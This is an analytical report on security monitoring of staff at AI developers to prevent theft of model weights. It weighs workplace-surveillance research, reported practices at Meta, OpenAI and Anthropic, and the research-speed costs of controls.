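Monitoring can also signal distrust. Employees who think the company has broken an unspoken bargain may respond in kind by putting in less effort or ignoring its rules. Siegel and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the extra rule-breaking.

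Employees may also fear being misjudged, because logs record what they did but not why. An engineer who has to explain why they opened 190 files during an outage may open fewer next time, even if the repair takes longer. How common this fear becomes probably depends more on how many false alerts staff hear about than on how many occur. If an analyst clears an alert by checking the duty roster, the engineer never learns of it.

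In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) propose that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct. They surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those who were monitored were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, disregard instructions, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose.

The survey couldn't establish what caused this, so the researchers gave another 200 employees a series of tasks and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. Everyone then had an opportunity to cheat, and those who believed they were under surveillance were more likely to take it. They were also more likely to say that the person overseeing the surveillance was responsible for their behavior.

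Security software could have a similar effect. An engineer who would once have hesitated to email a design document home might assume that the software would block the email if sending it were a problem.

The experiment is better evidence of causation than the survey, but it was small. If about 30 percent of people cheated, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 100 would be about plus or minus 13 percentage points. The article is written for managers and doesn't report how large the difference was. The participants also weren't risking their careers by cheating, and cheating on a short task is very different from copying model weights for a foreign buyer.

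### Restaurants where monitoring reduced theft

The best evidence in favor of monitoring comes from a setting where theft was common. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 American restaurants from five chains that installed software to detect theft by servers, such as taking a customer's cash and then canceling the sale on the computer. Each week the software sent managers a list of cases so obvious that the server could not plausibly defend them.

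The vendor's installation schedule, rather than how much staff stole, determined when each restaurant got the software. The researchers could therefore compare restaurants that had it with those still waiting, which provides stronger evidence of cause and effect than most workplace studies do.

Identifiable theft fell by 22 percent, or $24 a week per restaurant. The effect grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7 percent, and tips rose by 0.3 percentage points from an average of 14.8 percent of the bill.

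The rise in revenue was more than 120 times the drop in identifiable theft. One explanation is that servers who could no longer steal worked harder for tips. Another is that the software also deterred a lot of theft it couldn't identify. In the version published two years later, Pierce and colleagues (2015) also consider whether servers responded to a greater sense of fairness, or to the impression that managers were watching everything more closely.

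Most of the improvement came from existing staff changing their behavior. Servers with a record of theft became more likely to leave, but they didn't tend to leave in the two weeks after a theft, as they would have if managers had been firing them. Pierce and colleagues suspect these servers went to places where stealing was easier.

The restaurants adopted a second product that ranked servers by performance at the same time, so some of the gain might have come from that. However, bartenders, who weren't ranked, improved in much the same way. The researchers also couldn't tell whether servers had switched to stealing things the software didn't cover, such as food.

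*The Invisible Eye* provides some further support for monitoring. It reports that call center employees handled calls better when their work was assessed more often, although this is also a correlation.

### A factory that produced more behind curtains

In 2009 a researcher made it harder for managers to watch the workers at a factory in China that assembled mobile data cards. During an earlier visit, students working on the assembly lines had noticed that operators knew faster methods than the official ones but hid them when managers came near. One student said that the worker who filled in the hourly production board always wrote 240 units without checking the count, because managers would come over to complain if the number missed the target.

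The researcher had planned to make the lines more visible, but a worker said the workers would be much more productive behind curtains. The factory then put curtains around two of its 16 lines for five months. Output on those lines rose from an average of 216 working units an hour to 240, while output on the others stayed at about 218. Adjusted for other differences between the lines and days, the estimated gain was 15 to 21 units an hour, or roughly 7 to 10 percent.

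Behind the curtains, workers moved to wherever a bottleneck formed, learned each other's jobs and tried 16 new ideas in the first week. They also translated the English error messages on their computers so they didn't have to wait for an engineer.

The workers probably didn't produce more just because they knew they were in an experiment, since the night shift thought the curtains were for the day shift and its output rose too. But the experiment covered only two lines, and the workers did the same few tasks 2,400 times a shift.

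Monitoring also continued behind the curtains. Managers could no longer see how people worked, but they still knew how much people produced because the factory's computers counted every unit. The workers even asked for a large screen inside the curtains to show their progress.

### Why the results differ

The restaurant software reported specific acts that had no innocent explanation, whereas managers in the factory could see any departure from the official method, including many that were improvements.

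A rule that blocks copying weights to a personal account is like the restaurant software, because almost nobody has a good reason to copy them there. A score that rises when someone reads unfamiliar code is more like a factory manager looking for unofficial methods, because engineers also read unfamiliar code to learn. The score seems more likely than the rule to discourage useful work.

The effects of monitoring also depend on how managers use the data. In *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust*, Thiel, McClean and colleagues (2024) found that performance fell and misbehavior rose when supervisors used monitoring to control people, and contrasted this with using it to help people develop. In Siegel and colleagues' data, monitoring had a correlation of −0.25 with job satisfaction where people also had performance targets and −0.08 where they didn't. Only two samples had targets, so the difference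 is uncertain, but it is one reason to keep security logs out of performance reviews.

Pay may also explain part of the difference. Restaurant servers who stopped stealing could make up some of the money by earning more tips, but a salaried researcher who stops copying files has no similar reason to do more research.

The restaurant result is also hard to apply to rare crimes. Servers had identifiable losses in about 13 percent of their working weeks, so there was plenty of theft to deter. If two people a year steal from an AI developer and monitoring deters 22 percent of such thefts, it would prevent about one theft every two and a quarter years. Preventing even one could be very valuable if it involved model weights, but the company would struggle to detect the change in its own records.

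### What might soften the harm

Openness about monitoring has the broadest research support. Ravid and colleagues linked it to better attitudes across many studies. Thiel and colleagues cite a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised employees' acceptance of it by about 70 percent. That increase would be modest if acceptance rose from 10 to 17 percent, but large if it rose from 50 to 85 percent. Employees can also accept monitoring and still resent it.

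A company can be open about the kinds of records it keeps and who may read them without revealing thresholds or the locations of decoys.

The evidence that it helps to state a purpose for monitoring is weaker. Siegel and colleagues found too few studies to compare monitoring for the employees' benefit with monitoring for the company's, and no clear difference between giving a business reason and giving none. *Workplace Surveillance*, a research summary by Ethical Systems, describes a study in which people thought worse of companies that monitored heavily, even when given the most common justifications. An explanation may therefore help more when monitoring is moderate than when the company reads everything.

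To keep monitoring to a narrow purpose, a company probably has to limit how it later uses the data. If it says it records file transfers to find theft and then uses the records to check who works at weekends, staff have good reason to doubt its next promise.

To test the effect of fair treatment, Thiel and colleagues varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether participants received the cash reward they had been promised. Monitored people cheated less when they felt they had been treated fairly. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that how a company handles accusations and appeals could affect the conduct of employees who are never investigated.

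Thiel and colleagues also recommend giving employees a say in when monitoring is appropriate and access to the data collected about them, though their experiment didn't test either idea. Both seem sensible for security monitoring, within limits. For example, staff could help decide which private websites the software ignores, but a thief shouldn't be able to check which transfers it recorded.

Surprisingly, monitoring was more strongly associated with stress and low job satisfaction when the system gave people feedback. Its correlation with job satisfaction was −0.31 with feedback and −0.10 without, and its correlation with stress was 0.27 with feedback and −0.02 without. These figures come from only two samples for satisfaction and four for stress, and most feedback of this kind is about how fast someone works. A message explaining why the software blocked an upload is quite different and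 may save an engineer frustration, but these studies don't show whether it would.

### How Meta's staff reacted to keystroke recording

In April 2026, Meta, which develops AI models, announced a program that recorded employees' keystrokes and mouse movements. The program was meant to train AI, and Meta did not present it as a way to catch thieves or measure productivity. The company argued that "our models need real examples of how people actually use" computers and said it would use the data for nothing else (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*).

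Meta employees initially couldn't opt out of the program. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that they worried the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and that some feared Meta would use the data to build systems to replace them. A petition against the program had more than 1,500 signatures by early June and later passed 1,800.

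In June Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. They could also ask for a permanent exemption, although Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request. Opponents said these changes weren't enough and demanded that the company scrap the program "entirely, immediately, forever".

Later that month, a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could access the recorded data, which included private conversations. Meta paused the program, according to *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026). It was still suspended two months later. Meta said that participation would be optional if the program returned. It hasn't said whether it used the data to train any models.

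The petition shows that many employees objected strongly, but it doesn't measure morale across the company. The reports also don't show whether the program affected anyone's work or led people to resign.

Some of the objections would also apply to security monitoring. Keystroke recordings are worth stealing because they contain passwords, and recordings of administrators' sessions are worth stealing too. A security team can avoid much of this risk by logging events, such as a file being copied to a drive, instead of everything a person types.

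Meta's concessions would be much less useful in a security program. An employee could pause the recording while copying files, and a thief would opt out if the program were optional. A developer that wants staff to accept security monitoring therefore has to rely more on limiting what it collects and treating people fairly.

Security monitoring can also damage trust through what happens after an alert. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

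### How far this applies to AI researchers

None of these studies measured how AI researchers respond to security monitoring. The people in Siegel and colleagues' samples were 29 years old on average, and many were students or clerical workers. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier. The studies often measured performance as speed or accuracy on a simple task, but a researcher may spend months on an idea before anyone can tell whether it was good. The lack of an average effect on performance is therefore weak evidence that monitoring would not affect research.

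The way the factory's workers improved their output may be relevant to AI research, even though their products have little in common with it. The workers tried things that might fail, and wanted to do so before managers asked about them. Researchers try things that might fail all the time, and they may need even more freedom to do so because much of their work has no official method.

It is also unclear how employees would react to monitoring by language models. Software that counts calls records how much an employee does, but a model that reads every message can pick up complaints, jokes and doubts about the company. Ravid and colleagues' results suggest that employees would dislike the model more because it is more invasive. Some might prefer it to a manager reading their messages, especially if no person ever reads the harmless ones. The older studies can't show which reaction would be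 more common.

Researchers may respond by moving their conversations to personal phones or meeting in person, much as the factory workers hid their methods. A developer that reads everyone's work messages could therefore have less useful records than one that reads them only during an approved investigation. The remaining messages would also come disproportionately from people who had nothing to hide or hadn't thought about the monitoring.

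AI researchers can leave more easily because their skills are scarce. Ethical Systems cites research that found job applicants were less likely to accept an offer from a company with heavy monitoring. It also cites work that suggests monitoring may increase turnover, perhaps indirectly. If monitoring raised annual turnover from 10 to 12 percent at a developer with 1,000 researchers, the company would lose another 20 people a year, each of whom might take years of experience to a competitor.

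Those departures could also create a security problem, because insiders who steal intellectual property often do so shortly before they leave. Twenty more departures would mean 20 more people going through that period, although someone who leaves because they dislike monitoring isn't necessarily more likely to steal.

Employees at AI developers may react more mildly. Many researchers own shares in their company or believe that a stolen model could be dangerous, so they may see protecting the weights as part of their job. They also have less reason to leave for a competitor if it monitors its staff just as closely. These arguments are plausible for monitoring aimed at serious theft, but they would do little to justify reading messages for signs of discontent.

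A developer could measure the effect on its own staff by using the design of the restaurant study. It would introduce a new form of monitoring to teams in random order and compare resignations and survey answers between teams that have it and teams that don't yet. With about 325 people in each group, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect on stress as large as the average in Siegel and colleagues' data. It would need more people if members of the same team tended to give similar answers. An outside organization should collect the answers, because people who have just learned that their employer is monitoring them may not believe its survey is anonymous.

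## Choosing how much to monitor and what it costs in research speed

A developer can limit the strain on its staff by closely monitoring fewer of them. Asset-centered monitoring records everyone and everything that accesses what is worth stealing, such as the model weights. Person-centered monitoring collects employees' messages, and sometimes recordings of their screens, whatever they are working on.

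### Watching assets and watching people

| Theft | Would watching assets catch it? | Would watching people catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer copies weights to another cloud account | Probably, from the storage log | Only if a message or screen recording shows it |
| An outsider downloads training code through a stolen account | Probably, if the company watches that code | Probably not, because the outsider has no need to write to colleagues |
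| An engineer slowly collects files needed for the job | Perhaps, but it looks like work | Perhaps, if the engineer discusses the plan in writing |
| A researcher emails a friend a two-line description of a method | No | Perhaps |
| A researcher explains the method over dinner | No | No |

Watching assets also covers accounts that don't belong to employees, such as those of AI agents and a cloud provider's technicians. But the company has to know what its assets are. The OpenAI engineer charged with bugging a conference room also allegedly used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and who was likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). A log of who read the weights would not have recorded these searches. If a company treats its internal search tool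 as an asset, it can look for such searches without reading anyone's messages, though an executive's assistant might run the same searches for legitimate reasons.

Monitoring all staff messages instead of only access to the weights increases the number of alerts even more than the number of people monitored. Suppose that 200 of a developer's 5,000 staff can reach the weights and that each reads them ten times a week. If the software wrongly flags 0.1 percent of those 2,000 reads, analysts get two false alerts a week. If all 5,000 staff write 100 messages each workday, the same error rate produces 2,500 false alerts from 2.5 million messages a week. Reviewing those alerts at ten minutes each would occupy about ten analysts full time. To keep false alerts to two a week, the software could wrongly flag only one message in 1.25 million.

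### Three levels of monitoring

The levels below are one way to divide the choices, and each includes everything in the row above it.

| Level | What the company collects | Whom it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Logs on critical systems | Reads of weights and important code, administrators' changes, outgoing traffic | Mainly people who use those systems |
| Device and transfer monitoring | Files that staff copy, upload or email, and behavioral scores | Everyone with a company laptop |
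| Full communications review | The text of all messages, and perhaps screen recordings | All staff, and outsiders who write to them |

Any developer with weights worth stealing has good reason to log activity on its critical systems, because investigators depend on those logs and the logging intrudes on few people's privacy.

Moving up to device monitoring makes sense when employees can take valuable material out by a route that the system logs miss. An exercise in which a tester gets design documents out through a laptop would be good evidence of such a route. Before adding monitoring, the company should consider removing the material from the devices. If researchers have copies of weights on their laptops, deleting them costs less than monitoring every laptop, and it also protects the weights if an outsider steals a laptop.

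A full review of staff communications needs a much stronger justification. It might catch a research secret in a short message that every other control would miss, but no one has published a test of this on real staff email. A developer should therefore run its own test first, in which volunteers reword invented secrets and send them. It should also have evidence of a serious loss, or a specific threat, that tighter access limits wouldn't have addressed. Even then, it could start with only the people who know a particular secret, perhaps 30 of them, and set an end date that only someone outside the security team can extend.

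A company can use the same software for two levels of monitoring. If investigators use OpenAI's reported leak-tracing tool only after a leak and with approval, most employees are monitored little more than they would be under device monitoring alone. Running the tool every day on everyone would amount to full communications review.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has hired people from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff. The company told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. It had warned investors about applicants with false identities and about states or competitors pressuring employees after they join. Those threats are a reason to pay attention to people as well as files, since a coerced employee may have normal access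 and a clean record. They don't show that reading everyone's messages would help.

Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal combines both approaches, because it covers records of AI development but is partly meant to expose insiders. The company hasn't said whether those records include ordinary chat and email.

In February 2026 Anthropic also listed several experimental security projects it might start. One was continuous vetting of people in high-risk roles, under defined criteria for screening and monitoring. Another would have made staff use models only through a programming interface, even for research and training, so that they never handled the raw weights. This would reduce the number of people who need close monitoring, but it might hinder researchers who study a model's internal workings. Anthropic chose two other projects from that round, an isolated research environment and a way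 to verify models' answers. It hasn't said whether it pursued the vetting or interface ideas elsewhere.

### OpenAI's compartments

A developer can also shrink the group it has to watch by splitting research into compartments. If only 50 of its 5,000 employees can open a project's files, a leak from that project has 50 obvious suspects. But the other 4,950 can't spot mistakes in the project or reuse its code.

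OpenAI limits information about a project to staff cleared for it, a practice it calls "tenting". It applied this rule to o1, a reasoning model it developed in 2024. The restrictions made collaboration between teams harder and slowed development, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). One person said that "you either had everything or nothing". According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, only cleared employees could discuss o1 in shared office spaces, and some staff found the rules almost impossible to work with.

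Both articles summarize the same Financial Times report, which relied on unnamed sources, and neither gives a figure for the delay. OpenAI later relaxed the system so that people could get the information they needed on one project without being cleared for others. That probably improved security as well as speed, because under an all-or-nothing rule, someone who needs one document gets access to the whole project.

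Constantin reports that the company still had "tented spaces" and turnstiles in its offices in November 2026. Meta goes further with its Superintelligence Lab, which has a building that other staff can't enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told reporters that its code was widely accessible within the company. They said most of it was in a single repository, where anyone with access could find details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can guard a project closely and still leave useful clues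 to it in shared code.

Fixing security gaps late has taken many engineers away from other work. In August 2026 a senior executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense. OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

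### Anthropic's isolated environments

In February 2026, Anthropic planned to measure how much people would be slowed down by much stricter security before adopting it. It would build a very small imitation of its research systems on isolated networks, with a few controlled remote connections and matching physical security.

On May 5, before the project was finished, Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years. It expects that powerful AI may arrive in that period, so a defense that takes longer could come too late. It also gave the project more time so that the same people could work on ordinary security improvements first.

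By October 19 Anthropic had built prototype environments and was running workloads in them to test how much productivity would be lost. It had looked into the systems that would take longest to change, listed the controls it would need and begun using some of them. It hadn't focused on the physical security in the original plan. The company now intends to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future".

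That plan doesn't settle the doubt from May, because a network suited to running a model could still be impractical for developing the next one. Servers that answer customers need few outside connections, but researchers install new software, bring in data and read outside papers, and their needs can change within a day.

Anthropic hasn't published how much the prototypes reduced productivity, which kinds of work it tested or how many people took part. It had also planned a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, but it gave neither in its October update and didn't say whether it still doubts that its researchers could work this way. Even without technical details, other developers would benefit from knowing, for example, whether a typical experiment took 5 percent or 50 percent longer. A small prototype may also fail to reveal some slowdowns, such as the wait for approvals when hundreds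 of people request them at once.

### What ten minutes a day would have to buy

A hypothetical developer with 1,000 researchers adds a control, such as an extra approval before moving files, that takes each of them ten minutes a day. All figures in this example are invented.

Together the researchers lose 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours, every day. That is the work of 21 people, or 2.1 percent of each researcher's eight-hour day. Over 230 working days, they lose about 38,000 hours. Checking all 266 alerts in the earlier example took at most 266 hours a year, so a control that adds little to the security team's budget can still take up far more of everyone else's time.

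If an hour of a researcher's time is worth $300, the control costs $11.5 million a year. It repays that if:

reduction in the yearly chance of theft × loss from a theft ≥ yearly cost

If a theft would cost the company $1 billion, the control has to reduce the yearly chance of theft by 1.15 percentage points ($11.5 million / $1 billion). The table repeats the calculation with other guesses.

| Value of a researcher's hour | Theft costs $100 million | Theft costs $1 billion | Theft costs $10 billion |
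|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | 5.8 points | 0.58 points | 0.06 points |
| $300 | 11.5 points | 1.2 points | 0.12 points |
| $1,000 | 38 points | 3.8 points | 0.38 points |

The highest figure is more than 600 times the lowest, and nobody can say with much confidence which cell fits a real developer. The chance of theft without the control matters just as much. In the middle case, if that chance is 2 percent a year, the control must prevent more than half of thefts to repay its cost, while at 20 percent it need only prevent 6 percent of them. At 1 percent, the control can't repay its cost even if it prevents every theft.

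Measuring losses in time instead of money avoids pricing a researcher's hour. Losing 2.1 percent of the year sets research back by about five working days. To make up for that delay, the control has to reduce the yearly chance of theft by about 4 percentage points if a theft would wipe out a six-month lead over a rival, or by 25 points if the lead is only one month.

Even the estimate of five days is uncertain. Losing ten minutes may not delay anything if experiments mostly wait for computing power, but a control that interrupts researchers several times a day may take up much more than ten minutes of useful work. The calculation also leaves out harm to the public from a stolen model, so a developer that counts only its own losses will probably spend too little on protecting weights.

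A developer should try a slow control on the people closest to the most valuable assets before extending it to everyone. This conclusion depends less on the guesses. Applying the same control only to the 50 researchers who handle the weights would cost a twentieth as much, which would lower the reduction needed in the middle case from 1.15 points to 0.06.

It can also replace some guesses with measurements. Approval systems record how long people wait, and exercises show whether a tester gets less material out with the control in place. The chance that someone will attempt a theft remains a guess.

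### What to tell staff

Staff should know which systems the company monitors, whether people or software read the content of their messages, who can approve a search and how they can challenge a finding. The law may require some of this disclosure. New York, for example, requires private employers to give new staff written notice if they monitor email, phone or internet use.

The company should announce a move to a higher level of monitoring before it starts collecting the extra records. It can also give staff yearly totals, such as how many people it interviewed after an alert and how many of them it cleared. If it interviewed 13 people and cleared 12, employees can judge whether that seems reasonable.

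The company should keep secret the names of people under investigation and any gaps it hasn't closed yet, as well as alert thresholds, decoy locations and exercise dates. Whether to disclose how long it keeps logs is a harder choice. Employees have a fair interest in knowing how long the company keeps records about them, but a thief who knew could wait until the evidence was deleted. The company could give the exact period for messages and personal data and only a minimum, such as "at least a year", for logs of who read the weights.

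### When to cut a control back

A rule is worth reviewing if analysts no longer open its alerts or if the alerts never reveal a real problem. Suppose a rule raises 500 alerts in a year and all are false. If 0.6 percent of its alerts were real, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of getting 500 false ones in a row, so the true share is probably lower. The company would then have to check at least 167 alerts, on average, to find one theft. Before it turns the rule off, a second reviewer should check a sample of closed cases, because an analyst may have dismissed a real theft. The company can usually keep the underlying log after turning off the rule, since logging takes none of the researchers' time and the records might matter in a later investigation.

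By contrast, a year without alerts is no reason to remove a decoy, because it costs almost nothing and interrupts nobody.

A growing number of exceptions to a control suggests that it doesn't fit the work. If 40 percent of transfers bypass an approval rule, honest researchers still wait for approval on the other 60 percent, while a thief can look for an exception to use. The company might narrow the rule to cover only the most valuable files and then close the exceptions it no longer needs.

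Departures are harder to interpret. At a developer where 100 of 1,000 researchers leave in a normal year, 112 or more would leave about one year in nine by chance. A rise is more likely to be due to the new control if it is concentrated in teams that have the control, or if people mention it when they resign. The company shouldn't wait for resignations before acting if surveys already show that a control is making people want to leave.

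Reducing a control should require approval from someone outside the team requesting the change, since a thief would also want fewer controls. Nickolas Sharp, for example, shortened how long Ubiquiti kept its logs to hide his own downloads. The developer can first suspend the control for a few teams and run the same exercises with and without it. If testers get no further without the control, the developer can remove it and save researchers the ten minutes it takes.
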